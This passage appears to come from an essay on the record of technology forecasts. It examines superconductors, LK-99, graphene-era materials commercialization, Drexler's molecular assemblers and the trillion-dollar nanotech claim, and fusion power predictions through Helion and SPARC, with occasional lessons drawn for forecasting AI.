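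In July 1987 President Reagan told a federal conference that these discoveries had brought the world to the threshold of a new age. Journalists and officials spoke of power lines without losses, levitating trains and faster computers. They seldom gave dates, so we can judge how much of what they described came true but not how late it was. Some specialists were more careful. Simon Foner and Terry Orlando of MIT called their 1988 article in *Technology Review* "Superconductors: The Long Road Ahead".

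A power cable has to bend around a drum, and the new materials were ceramics that cracked. They also lost most of their capacity wherever two crystals met. In 1988 IBM researchers grew pairs of crystals joined at known angles and measured how much current could cross the joint before superconductivity failed. The limit fell steeply as the angle increased. Later work described the fall as roughly exponential:

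*J*(θ) ≈ *J*₀ × e^(−θ/θ₀)

Here *J*₀ is the limit inside a single crystal, θ is the angle between the two crystals, and θ₀ is about 4 or 5 degrees. A misalignment of 10 degrees reduces the limit to about a tenth of *J*₀, and 20 degrees reduces it to only 1 or 2%. In an ordinary ceramic the crystals point in all directions, so the record current of a single crystal was nearly irrelevant to how much a wire could carry.

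Engineers first packed a bismuth-based compound into silver tubes and rolled them flat, which lined up its plate-shaped crystals. This worked, but it used a lot of silver. Later, they coated a flexible metal strip with thin layers of aligned crystals and added a superconducting film a micrometer or two thick on top. The film's crystals line up with those underneath, so the orientation of neighboring crystals differs by only a few degrees along hundreds of meters of tape. Companies began selling this tape in useful lengths in the mid-2000s, about 20 years after Bednorz and Müller's discovery.

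The tape now has a few uses. A one-kilometer superconducting cable went into service in the German city of Essen in 2014, and in 2017 the US National High Magnetic Field Laboratory used the tape in a magnet that reached 32 tesla. Developers of fusion machines also want it for their magnets. But most hospital MRI scanners still use an older niobium alloy cooled with helium, and almost all power lines are copper or aluminum. The demonstration came quickly, but a competitive product took two decades and serves only a few specialized buyers. After 40 years, high-temperature superconductors are still not widely used.

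### LK-99

In July 2023 a group in South Korea reported that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, superconducted at room temperature and normal pressure. The group reported a sharp drop in resistance near 105 °C and showed a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. Enthusiasts soon made the same predictions about power lines and trains as in 1987.

Laboratories around the world made their own samples of LK-99 within weeks. The original material contained copper sulfide, an impurity whose resistance drops when its crystal structure changes at about 104 °C. Ordinary magnetism could explain the partial floating. A team at the Max Planck Institute for Solid State Research in Stuttgart then grew LK-99 crystals without the impurity and found that they were insulators. By mid-August most specialists had concluded that LK-99 was not a room-temperature superconductor.

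Forecasts built on LK-99 failed because its reported superconductivity was never confirmed, whereas graphene and the ceramic superconductors did what their discoverers reported but were hard to turn into products. Doubt about a discovery should shrink quickly once independent laboratories have repeated it. Doubt about a product should remain, because repeating a measurement on a small crystal is weak evidence of what a kilometer of tape will cost. Similarly, when outsiders can check an AI result, such as a mathematical proof, doubt about it should shrink quickly once they have done so, but doubt that companies will rely on the same system should remain.

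### Displacing a material that already works

Most of the famous forecasts for both materials were that they would replace an established one. Graphene was to replace silicon in chips and indium tin oxide, the usual transparent conductor, in screens, and superconductors were to replace copper. An established material has factories that are already paid for, engineers who know its faults, and customers who have approved it. Carbon black, a conductive powder that graphene would have to displace in many plastics, is made on a global scale and sold at low margins, as IDTechEx points out.

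The older material can also improve in the meantime. The Graphene Flagship's market analysis forecast that graphene powder would become 12% cheaper each year. At that rate, a new material that costs twice as much as its rival for the same performance would match the rival's price in a little over five years if that price stayed the same. If the rival became 6% cheaper each year, it would take more than ten years.

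A new material has no competitor to beat when no existing material can do the job. Magnets made only from niobium conductors cannot get much beyond 23 tesla, so a laboratory that wanted a 32-tesla superconducting magnet had to use the new tape and accept its price. Carbon nanotubes followed a similar path. Their makers built too much capacity before they had enough customers, and strong demand for the most common type came only in recent years, from lithium-ion batteries. Someone forecasting AI could ask, for each use, whether the system has to beat an established method or does a job nobody could do before.

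Several organizations have estimated the delay, but they measure different intervals. The Materials Genome Initiative, an American research program, gives 20 years as the typical time from discovery to commercialization, according to the American Ceramic Society's *Commercialization of carbon nanotubes and their surprisingly long history*. The Flagship's *Bringing graphene and new materials to market* gives an average of 30 years from invention. In the McKinsey article *The path to improved returns in materials commercialization*, Boren, Chan and Musso find that up to 20 years can pass between a product's launch and substantial revenue. The US National Academies reported that completely replacing one material with another takes at least a decade and more typically as much as 25 years.

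By these figures, graphene has not been especially slow. Someone who applied the 20-year figure in 2004 would have expected commercial products around 2024, which is close to what happened. If full replacement takes another 25 years, it would come in about 2049. Forecasters who got it wrong assumed that an unusually good material would be adopted faster than others.

The 20- and 30-year figures are rough. The Materials Genome Initiative wants to halve the delay, and the Flagship had its own slow progress to explain, so both had some reason to quote a long one. More importantly, the average excludes materials that never leave the laboratory, because they have no commercialization date. The figures therefore correspond to the seven to ten years that Seymour Fox gave for the textbook teams that finished. Fox also said that 40% of the teams never finished, but nobody in this literature gives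 an equivalent failure rate for new materials.

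## Nanotechnology: an unbuilt design and a redefined goal

Molecular manufacturing began with calculations about machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas graphene and the ceramic superconductors existed before anyone forecast products made from them.

The American engineer K. Eric Drexler outlined the idea in a 1981 paper and made it famous in a 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He called the machines assemblers. Each would hold a reactive molecule in exactly the right position to bond to a chosen spot on a workpiece, then do the same with the next molecule until the object was complete. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, writes that Drexler expected assemblers to make products of absolute precision without pollution, and to allow the settlement of the solar system and something close to immortality.

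### How an assembler would work

In one of Drexler's proposed reactions, a tool holds a carbon atom by a double bond and presses it into a strained part of the workpiece, where the atom forms new bonds. The tool then twists by 90 degrees, which breaks half of the double bond, and pulls away, which breaks the other half and leaves the atom on the workpiece.

Drexler calculated that such devices could perform around a million steps per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. A device that added a million atoms per second would still need 1.6 billion years to build a gram of diamond, which contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. The plan therefore required enormous numbers of devices, and the cheapest way to get them was to have them copy themselves. A device that copied itself every hour would have more than 16 million descendants after a day. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small,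 Small, Small World* compares this with potatoes, which contain intricate molecular machinery but cost less than a dollar a pound because a potato can make more potatoes.

### The argument about fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley also campaigned for federal research on nanotechnology. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he wrote that putting every atom in its place would require "magic fingers", according to the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded.

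Smalley reasoned that a machine would have to control every atom near the reaction, with a finger for each. But fingers are made of atoms too, so they would not all fit into a space about a nanometer (a billionth of a meter) across. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His "sticky fingers" problem was that an atom would bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter, which *Chemical & Engineering News* printed in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living things, and ribosomes, the structures in cells that make proteins, both work without them. An assembler would likewise bring whole molecules together, and existing bonds would hold the atoms in each molecule in place.

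Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but asked where the machine would get its enzymes and how it would detect and replace damaged ones. He also argued that enzymes work only in water, so they cannot make anything unstable in water. Living things build an enormous variety of structures, but no silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. Smalley asked Drexler to describe any way he had to do enzyme-like chemistry without water.

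Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. Computer-controlled conveyors and positioning devices would bring molecules together in the right orientation and keep them away from anything else they might react with. Chemists already made metals, semiconductors and diamond without enzymes. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the conditions or choose a different target.

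In his last letter, Smalley compared this to trying to make two people fall in love by pushing them together. He argued that a robot arm could force a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. He also took the lack of a working strategy as a sign that Drexler implicitly agreed with him.

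Drexler was right that he had not proposed a machine with the fingers Smalley described. Smalley's claim about water was also too strong. The National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006) points out that the proteins that produce oxygen in photosynthesis do not operate in a watery environment. But neither man could settle how many reactions were reliable without experiments. Smalley's objections did not prove that assemblers were impossible, but Drexler still had not shown how to make one.

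### The missing first machine

The same week the letters appeared, a new US law required a study of whether molecular self-assembly could be used in manufacturing. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, assigned it to a committee, which decided to consider complex molecular manufacturing as well.

The committee found that Drexler's arguments used accepted science, but that nobody had demonstrated many of the key concepts. A computer model can show that a molecular gear would hold together, but not how to make one. According to the National Research Council, building such structures required "tools that do not yet exist". Researchers could calculate the speed, error rate and efficiency of the finished machines in theory, but could not predict them with confidence. The committee concluded that the arguments did not yet amount to a research plan, and recommended funding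 people who could produce experimental demonstrations.

An assembler could build other assemblers, so the difficulty was making the first one with existing tools. One possible starting point was the scanning tunneling microscope, whose sharp tip can move single atoms. By 2004 researchers had used such tips to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction and to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. These experiments were slow and very difficult, and the committee saw a "vast gulf" between them and a factory.

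In his letters, Drexler suggested starting instead with self-assembly, in which molecules in a liquid join up by themselves because their shapes fit. Chemists would use it to make simple molecular machines, use those to gain some control over where reactions happened, and then build better machines. The committee agreed that self-assembly could make materials and simple devices, but noted that it has no built-in way to correct errors. The chance of at least one error rises with size, as it does with flaws in a sheet of graphene. If one joint in a million goes wrong, about one in 22,000 objects with ten million joints will be perfect. Cells and factories deal with this by sorting parts and repairing mistakes, which requires more machinery.

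Drexler's calculations therefore gave some reason to think that molecular manufacturing was possible, but no basis for predicting when it would be achieved. The projections for chlorella were at least based on algae that people had already grown.

### Forecasts with dates

Drexler disliked predicting how long people would take to achieve something, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*, but others gave dates. Around 1999 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. Critics of his later AI forecasts often cite this miss. A 1993 prediction in *Wired*, preserved in a database at Elon University, was for molecular-size devices by around 2015 and the power of a million supercomputers in a pocket. Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, predicted that molecular assembly would help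 overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s.

The 2006 assessment contains two more cautious forecasts. Mihail Roco of the National Science Foundation, a US government research funder, expected products based on systems of purpose-designed molecules around 2015. The committee calculated that chipmakers would work at the scale of atoms in about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving every five years. Eight halvings would shrink the 90-nanometer features of the time to 0.35 nanometers, roughly the distance between atoms.

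| Forecast | Position in December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology by 2010 (Yudkowsky) | No assembler | Not reached |
| Molecular-sized devices and a million supercomputers in a pocket, around 2015 (*Wired*) | In 2015, the narrowest parts of chips were dozens of atoms wide, and a phone roughly matched one leading supercomputer of 1993 | Reached in a smaller form |
| Products made of designed molecular systems, around 2015 (Roco) | Much research and some prototypes | Reached in a smaller form |
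| Molecular assembly helps overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s (Kurzweil) | No assembler | Not yet due, if the decade's end is the deadline |
| Atomic-scale chipmaking around 2046, if the trend continued (National Research Council) | – | Not yet due |

The boldest forecasts did worst, although five forecasts are too few for a base rate.

### A new meaning for the word

While assemblers remained a design, governments spent billions on different research that was also called nanotechnology. In 1991, the NSF started a program Roco had proposed on making very small particles. By 1999, he and his colleagues had extended the idea to all materials and disciplines. They defined nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter between about 1 and 100 nanometers, where unusual phenomena make new applications possible (Roco 2023, *National Nanotechnology Initiative at 20 years*). President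 Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in January 2000, and it had spent about $40 billion by 2023.

A fine powder, a thin coating or a computer chip could meet this definition without any machine placing molecules one at a time. Drexler, who had popularized the word "nanotechnology", began calling his own goal "molecular manufacturing" to avoid confusion.

Some of the politicians who voted for the money apparently still had the older meaning in mind. One senator described nanotechnology as building a sculpture "atom by atom". The New Atlantis, a journal that took Drexler's side, argued that lawmakers thought they were investing in molecular manufacturing rather than stain-resistant trousers. It reported that virtually all of the money went to more ordinary research on small structures. The first products, from about 2001, were coatings containing nanoparticles, along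 with metals, plastics and ceramics with very fine internal structures. Officials could truthfully report progress in nanotechnology even though almost none of the money was going toward an assembler.

### One trillion dollars by 2015

The NSF also made a forecast that officials later declared a success. A workshop it held in 2000 estimated that the world nanotechnology market would reach $1 trillion a year by 2015. Roco (2003) explains in *Broader societal issues of nanotechnology* that the estimate came from an analysis of industrial research in the United States, Japan and Western Europe.

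Roco's description of which products counted toward the $1 trillion varied. Roco (2001), in *International Strategy for Nanotechnology Research and Development*, described them as products that nanotechnology would affect. He described them in 2003 as products in which it would play "a key role", and in 2023 as products that needed it to be competitive. A forecast that nanotechnology would create 2 million jobs was not independent evidence, because Roco calculated it by dividing $1 trillion by $500,000 of sales per worker.

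In 2014 the NSF announced that the target had been met two years early. The announcement, reprinted in Lab Manager as *Market report on emerging nanotechnology now available*, put sales at $339 billion in 2010, $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. The consulting firm Lux Research produced the figures from a survey that the NSF and the NNI's coordinating office had partly funded.

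These totals cover the full price of devices that have a nanoscale part. Roco says the value of the parts alone is difficult to separate. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* cites an example from another consulting firm, Cientifica, in which a $100 dose of a drug contains 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial. The dose adds $100 to the market total, a thousand times the value of the nanomaterial. Under Lux's rule, a whole Chevrolet Impala counted because one component contained nanoparticles.

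The table applies the rule to three products. The drug prices are Cientifica's, and the other figures are invented.

| Product | Units sold | Price | Value of nanoscale part | Sales counted at full price | Sales counting only the part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug dose | 1,000,000 | $100 | $0.10 | $100 million | $0.1 million |
| Car | 10,000 | $25,000 | $5 | $250 million | $0.05 million |
| Laptop | 100,000 | $1,000 | $150 | $100 million | $15 million |
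| Total | | | | $450 million | $15.15 million |

The full-price total is about 30 times the value of the nanoscale parts, and it can grow without anyone spending more. If the carmaker had sold the same cars the year before without the $5 part, adding it would have raised the total by $250 million.

Chips came to be counted as nanotechnology in much the same way. Roco estimates that chips with features below 100 nanometers brought in none of the semiconductor industry's revenue in 2000, about 60% in 2010, and 80–90% in 2020. Manufacturers had been shrinking features for decades, and once those features fell below 100 nanometers, their existing business met the definition of nanotechnology. An earlier Lux report put nanotechnology sales at $158 billion in 2004, but 92% of that came from established products such as chips and metal alloys, according to the National Research Council.

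Narrower counts gave much smaller numbers. *Nanotechnology Impact* (O'Neal, 2011) cites sales of $11.6 billion in 2009 and a forecast of just over $26 billion for 2015, less than 3% of the trillion-dollar forecast. Nanowerk (2010) thought the smaller forecast would look worse in a grant application but was more honest. Assembly's *Nanotech Frontiers* reports that Lux itself expected only $13 billion in sales of basic nanomaterials in 2014, against $2.6 trillion for the products containing them.

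Counting more than the price of the ingredient can be reasonable. A modern processor would be useless without its tiny transistors, so it makes sense to count its whole price. Lux argued that the economic impact would come from how people used the materials. But a car that contains a nanomaterial also needs steel, glass and rubber. Adding its full price to the total for each of these four industries would count the same car four times.

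The NSF's trillion-dollar forecast came true on time because its loose wording made it easy to meet. Larger forecasts did not come true on time, even when products are counted at full price. Roco's estimates of $1.19 trillion for 2013 and $3 trillion for 2020 imply that sales reached Lux's $2.6 trillion in about 2019, five years late. The NSF forecast's success provides no evidence that forecasts of assemblers were accurate.

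### What arrived instead

Several of the technologies that did arrive are impressive. The most advanced chips had more than 100 million transistors per square millimeter by 2020, according to the National Academies' *A Quadrennial Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2020). Manufacturers make them by projecting patterns of light onto silicon and etching away material, which is closer to fine printing than to the construction with molecules that Drexler proposed. In the Pfizer and Moderna Covid-19 vaccines, fatty particles less than 100 nanometers across carry the active ingredient into cells. These particles form when their ingredients mix in a liquid, and they don't have to be identical.

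Protein design comes closest to the original plan. Scientists can now use computers to design proteins that do not exist in nature, work for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Cells build these proteins with every atom in a specified place in the chain. This is progress along the route Drexler proposed in 1981, which began with engineered proteins. But the assemblers are still ribosomes, which work in water and make proteins rather than steel or silicon. Nobody has demonstrated a general-purpose assembler in the forty years since *Engines of Creation*.

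## Fusion power: steady progress and a receding date

Nobody has built an assembler, but physicists have been running fusion experiments since the 1950s and have a good measure of how close each machine comes to producing energy. Fusion machines improved enormously by this measure for 25 years, but the forecasts of fusion power still failed.

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the sun. The easiest reaction combines two forms of hydrogen, deuterium and tritium, into helium and a neutron. Nuclei repel each other, so they fuse readily only at around 150 million degrees Celsius. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose atoms have separated into nuclei and electrons. Many of the largest experiments hold the plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped chamber surrounded by magnets. Others use lasers to crush a tiny capsule of fuel, which has to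 burn before it flies apart.

### The triple product

The energy a plasma gives back depends largely on its density *n*, its temperature *T* and its energy confinement time *τ*, which is roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. Physicists multiply these three quantities to get the triple product.

The reason for multiplying them is that fusion has to produce heat faster than the plasma loses it. Nuclei collide in pairs, so fusion power rises with the square of the density. Near the working temperature, it also rises with roughly the square of the temperature. The stored heat is proportional to *n* × *T* and drains away over the time *τ*. Therefore:

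fusion power ÷ heat loss ∝ (*n*² × *T*²) ÷ (*n* × *T* / *τ*) = *n* × *T* × *τ*

In *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, Wurzel and Hsu (2021) calculate that an ideal deuterium-tritium plasma needs a triple product of 4.6 × 10²⁰ keV·s/m³ for fusion to release as much power as the plasma absorbs from outside. (The keV, or kiloelectronvolt, is used here as a measure of temperature.) At 2.9 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³ the plasma ignites, meaning it stays hot without outside heating.

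A denser plasma can make up for a shorter confinement time, but neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. An American experiment called MagLIF passed a triple product of 10²¹ at only 2.6 kiloelectronvolts, when the ideal is about 14. It was therefore much further from producing net energy than its triple product suggests.

### From plasma gain to affordable electricity

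Scientific gain, or *Q*, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. It leaves out the electricity lost in running the magnets or lasers and the heat lost in a turbine. Engineering gain includes both. It is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to keep itself running:

engineering gain = *e* × *h* × (*Q* + 1) − 1

Here *h* is the share of the electricity the plant uses that ends up as heat in the fuel, and *e* is the share of the resulting heat that becomes electricity. Wurzel and Hsu assume *e* is 0.4, and *h* is 0.7 for magnetic machines and 0.1 for lasers. With these values, a magnetic plant at *Q* = 1 would recover only 56% of the electricity it used. It would break even at a *Q* of about 2.6, and a laser plant would break even at 24. Wurzel and Hsu expect a practical power station to need a *Q* of at least 20 if it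 is magnetic and at least 100 if it uses lasers.

For forecasts of fusion power, the demonstration milestone is therefore a plant that produces more electricity than it consumes. Reaching a *Q* above 1 is an earlier step.

Producing affordable electricity is harder still. Neutrons carry 80% of the energy from deuterium-tritium fusion, and they damage the chamber and make it radioactive. In TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026), the engineer Mohamed Abdou warns that one failure inside the chamber could shut a plant for months. A plant that runs 45% of the year must recover twice as much of its construction cost from each unit of electricity as one that runs 90% of the year. Tritium is also rare, and half of it decays every 12.3 years, so a plant would have to make its own from lithium, which researchers have done only in the laboratory.

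### The trend from 1969 to 1995

In 1969 the Soviet tokamak T-3 reached a triple product of 2.0 × 10¹⁶. In February 1995 the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton reached 7.9 × 10²⁰, nearly 40,000 times as high, which works out to a doubling every 1.7 years. No tokamak has exceeded the 1995 figure, according to the table in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025).

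The trend extended from 1995 would have taken a tokamak past the ideal ignition level in about 1998 and to the value projected for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, in about 2000. Wurzel and Hsu now put ITER's result in 2039. Their 2021 paper put it in 2035, so it was 14 years away both times.

The usual explanation for the slowdown is money. Larger tokamaks hold their heat longer, but by the 1990s the next step up required a machine that cost billions. ITER's cost has passed $25 billion. The lack of a higher *Q* since the 1990s also partly reflects a change of goals, because researchers used the older machines to work on long pulses and prepare for ITER. The Joint European Torus (JET), in England, reached its best *Q*, 0.67, in 1997. In 2023 it released a record 69 megajoules in one experiment, at a *Q* of 0.37.

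The trend in the triple product was real, but extending it gave the wrong date for two reasons. Continuing the trend required machines nobody had paid for, and the triple product measured only part of what a power station needs. Wurzel and Hsu treat economics and public acceptance as equally important. Anyone extending a trend in AI test scores faces similar questions about what the next step would cost and what the test doesn't measure.

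### Promises from 1955 to 2010

The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha made the best-known early forecast in 1955, as president of a United Nations conference in Geneva. He predicted that scientists would learn to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Time's *The Atomic Future* (1955) reported this as a forecast of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha considered the date conservative.

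In effect, Bhabha had taken an outside view from a reference class with one member, nuclear fission, which releases energy by splitting heavy atoms. He pointed out that less than 15 years had passed since Enrico Fermi built the first fission reactor, according to IAEA (2008), an anniversary booklet from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Soviet Union already had a small fission power station, so 20 years for fusion looked generous.

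By 1958 the British physicist Peter Thonemann thought that reaching break-even might well take ten years, and that it would take at least ten more to learn whether an economic power station was feasible. John Cockcroft, who led British atomic research, agreed. In 1968 the American physicist David Rose said full-scale development could begin within five years and fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later (Temming, 2018, *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy*).

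Two forecasts from 2010 come from Long Now, a foundation that promotes long-term thinking. Ed Moses, then director of the National Ignition Facility in California, spoke of "clean fusion power this decade". The inventor Danny Hillis predicted only that by the end of 2020 an experiment would release more energy than it took to ignite the fuel.

In the last column, "at least" means that the wait continues.

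| Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Grade | Wait ÷ promised wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful fusion electricity by 1975 (Bhabha, as reported by Time) | None | Not reached | At least 3.6 |
| Break-even in about 1968 (Thonemann and Cockcroft) | *Q* above 1 in 2022 | Late | 6.4 |
| Power on the grid by 1993–2003 (Rose) | None | Not reached | At least 1.7 |
| Fusion power by 2020 (Moses) | None | Not reached | At least 1.6 |
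| Energy gain in an experiment by 2020 (Hillis) | *Q* above 1 in 2022 | Late | 1.2 |

Writers tend to remember the most striking failed predictions, but other experts were more cautious at the time. Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, called fusion a long-range project in 1955. Three years later, a deputy head of the IAEA wrote that all specialists already knew industrial fusion was very far away.

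### Forty-five published estimates

A larger collection of estimates should be less distorted by famous misses. Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023), in *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, gathered 45 publications from 1986 to 2022 that said how far away fusion was. They fitted curves to the estimates, one for a demonstration plant and one for commercial power. Their headline figures match the curve for a demonstration plant that feeds the grid:

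| Year of estimate | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The first estimate implied a plant by about 2011, but none existed by then. In the two decades after that estimate was made, the implied date moved back 29 years, to 2040. It then stayed there for ten years, as it should when a forecast is on track. Takeda and colleagues conclude that progress toward fusion is accelerating. But some of the recent estimates are private companies' target dates, and the record of cultured meat is a reason to treat a start-up's launch date with caution.

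These figures are less precise than their decimals imply. The collection contains only one estimate for a demonstration plant from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion "was 10 or 20 years away". The 1992 figure of 19.3 years depends heavily on that remark and on the shape of the curve. An estimate published in 1992 put commercial power 40 or 50 years away.

About a dozen entries also just repeat the joke that fusion is always 30, 40 or 50 years away. Takeda and colleagues recorded one as a 50-year estimate, although it comes from a 2011 book that set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away. They argue that an author who repeats the joke chooses which number to quote, so the number reflects the author's expectations. That may sometimes be true, but including these entries makes the collection closer to a survey of attitudes than a record of forecasts.

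Takeda and colleagues also fitted straight lines, but their paper is inconsistent about which slope is which. The text first gives a decline in the expected wait of 0.43 years per year for the first power plant and 0.25 for commercial power. The table and the text's next sentence reverse the figures, giving declines of 2.5 years per decade for the first plant and 4.3 for commercial power. Neither straight-line trend is statistically significant. With accurate forecasts, the expected wait would have shortened by ten years per decade.

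### The money that never came

Fusion researchers often reply that they promised power on the condition that governments paid for it. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion center, makes this case in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*. He writes that budgets rose after the 1970s oil crisis and collapsed when oil became cheap again, leaving fusion with "sub-critical" funding for about 20 years.

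A plan written at the height of the enthusiasm allows a test of this defense. The US fusion budget had grown from $33 million in 1972 to $166 million in 1976, according to *Starpower*, a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. In July 1976, the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) published its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan*, which described five levels of funding, called Logics, and gave a date for a demonstration reactor at each.

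| Logic | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978, in 1978 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research at an arbitrary level | Perhaps never | – |
| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | As much as researchers could usefully spend | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

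Logic II would have cost more in total than the faster plans, Logics III and IV, because the laboratories' running costs would have continued for more years. But the faster plans needed much more money early on. Logic III required $410 million in 1978, $755 million in 1982 and $879 million in 1988, all in 1978 dollars.

Congress did not keep this up. Stephen Dean, who had chaired the planning committee, writes in *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* that fusion had major budget cuts in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the United States built no major new facility after TFTR. The plan had called for three more generations of machines. For 1996, Congress provided 40% less than the Department of Energy had requested, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program*.

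The 1998 date depended on a condition that was not met, so it does not count as a miss. The planners had also warned that the lowest level of funding might never produce a practical system. None of the five grades fits a forecast whose condition failed, so leaving it out of the base rate is fairest.

However, this doesn't show that the money would have produced a reactor by 1998. Each generation of machines had to work well enough, and soon enough, to justify building the next. Even with Logic III funding, the planners' date for a tokamak ranged from 1995 to 2005, depending on results in physics and engineering. ITER has received far more money than any earlier fusion machine and is still late, although its $25 billion is only about a third of Logic III's cost in today's money. The defense is also weak for Bhabha, Cockcroft and Rose, whose quoted forecasts did not depend on a stated budget.

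A listener who wants to know when fusion will actually arrive has to estimate the chance of the funding as well:

chance of a plant by 1998 = chance of funding × chance of a plant if funded

If ERDA's planners had a 60% chance of success with full funding, and there was a 10% chance that Congress would pay for 20 years, the chance of a plant was 6%, ignoring the small chance of success without the money. The planners acknowledged that the need, intent and funding "are finally decided by others". When an AI forecast assumes ever greater spending on computers, its probability likewise needs to be multiplied by the chance of that spending.

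### The 2022 ignition result

On December 5, 2022, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) achieved the first *Q* above 1 in a controlled fusion experiment. Its 192 lasers delivered about 2.05 megajoules of light to the target, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules, for a *Q* of 1.5.

The result met a resolution criterion set in 1997, when a National Academies review defined ignition as producing more fusion energy than the laser energy put in. A shot in August 2021 had started a self-heating burn but fell short of that definition, with a *Q* of only about 0.7.

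The result is much less favorable when the electricity used by the lasers is counted. TechSpot puts that electricity at about 422 megajoules. Less than 0.5% of it reached the target as light, and the fusion energy released was equal to about 0.75% of it. Converting the fusion energy to electricity at 40% efficiency would have recovered about 1.3 megajoules, or 0.3% of what the lasers consumed. Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment", after the site of the Wright brothers' first flight, for the point when fusion energy equals the electricity a machine draws. To reach that point, NIF would have had to release about 134 times as much energy.

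NIF is a research machine, and its builders did not aim for efficient lasers. It has also improved quickly. By May 2025 it had exceeded a *Q* of 1 eight times, with a best result of 4.13. A power plant using NIF's lasers would need a *Q* of about 500 to break even on electricity. With lasers that were 10% efficient, about 20 times better than NIF's, it would need a *Q* of 24, still nearly six times NIF's record.

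Hillis's forecast therefore came true two years late if "used to ignite it" refers to the laser light, and has not yet come true if the phrase refers to the electricity. Moses's forecast of fusion power was wrong under either reading.

### Helion's changed promise

The American start-up Helion has made the boldest recent promises. It originally said its prototype, Polaris, could demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024. It also agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from its first commercial plant, Orion, starting in 2028, and said the plant would produce at least 50 megawatts after a ramp-up period.

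*Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported in September that Helion had softened both goals. Helion changed Polaris's goal from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". A machine that consumed 100 units of electricity and recovered one unit from fusion would meet the new goal but miss the old one by 99 units. Helion said that "net electricity" had no clear definition in the industry and caused confusion.

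On its website, Helion now promises "initial operations in 2028" for Orion, without saying what these are. A company executive said the plant would not reach its full 50 megawatts that year, and full power will not come before 2029 or 2030. The contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028, but it is unclear whether the plant must supply electricity by then.

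Polaris did not reach its 2024 goal as originally worded. The supply of electricity to Microsoft is not yet due. Grading that goal by its new wording would repeat the mistake of grading forecasts of molecular assemblers by sales of coatings and chips.

Two physicists have also questioned Helion's approach in papers published this year. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris would probably not produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Karl Lackner disputed the assumption that the nuclei in a future plant can stay much hotter than the electrons around them.

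Lackner's point matters because Helion's fuel is a mixture of deuterium and helium-3. Most of the energy from this reaction goes into charged particles, and a machine can turn that energy into electricity without a steam turbine. But by Wurzel and Hsu's figures, if electrons and nuclei are equally hot, this fuel needs a triple product nearly 50 times as high as deuterium and tritium need to reach a gain of 1. Hot electrons radiate energy away, so keeping them cooler than the nuclei would make that gain easier to reach.

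Helion replies that it can produce fusion and recover the energy before the nuclei cool, and that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates suggest. Under the formula for engineering gain, a machine with a *Q* of only 0.5 produces a surplus of 28% if 95% of the energy leaving the plasma becomes electricity and 90% of the recycled electricity returns as heating. If only 70% of the energy becomes electricity, the same machine loses energy overall. Nicolas describes himself as pessimistic about fusion companies in general, and Helion publishes less than its competitors do, so outsiders will need measurements from Polaris to settle the dispute.

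### SPARC and the next milestone

SPARC, a tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, follows a more familiar design. Its main novelty is magnets made with high-temperature superconducting tape, which let a smaller machine hold a hot plasma. In 2021 Wurzel and Hsu listed its projected results under 2025, and their 2025 update lists them under 2027.

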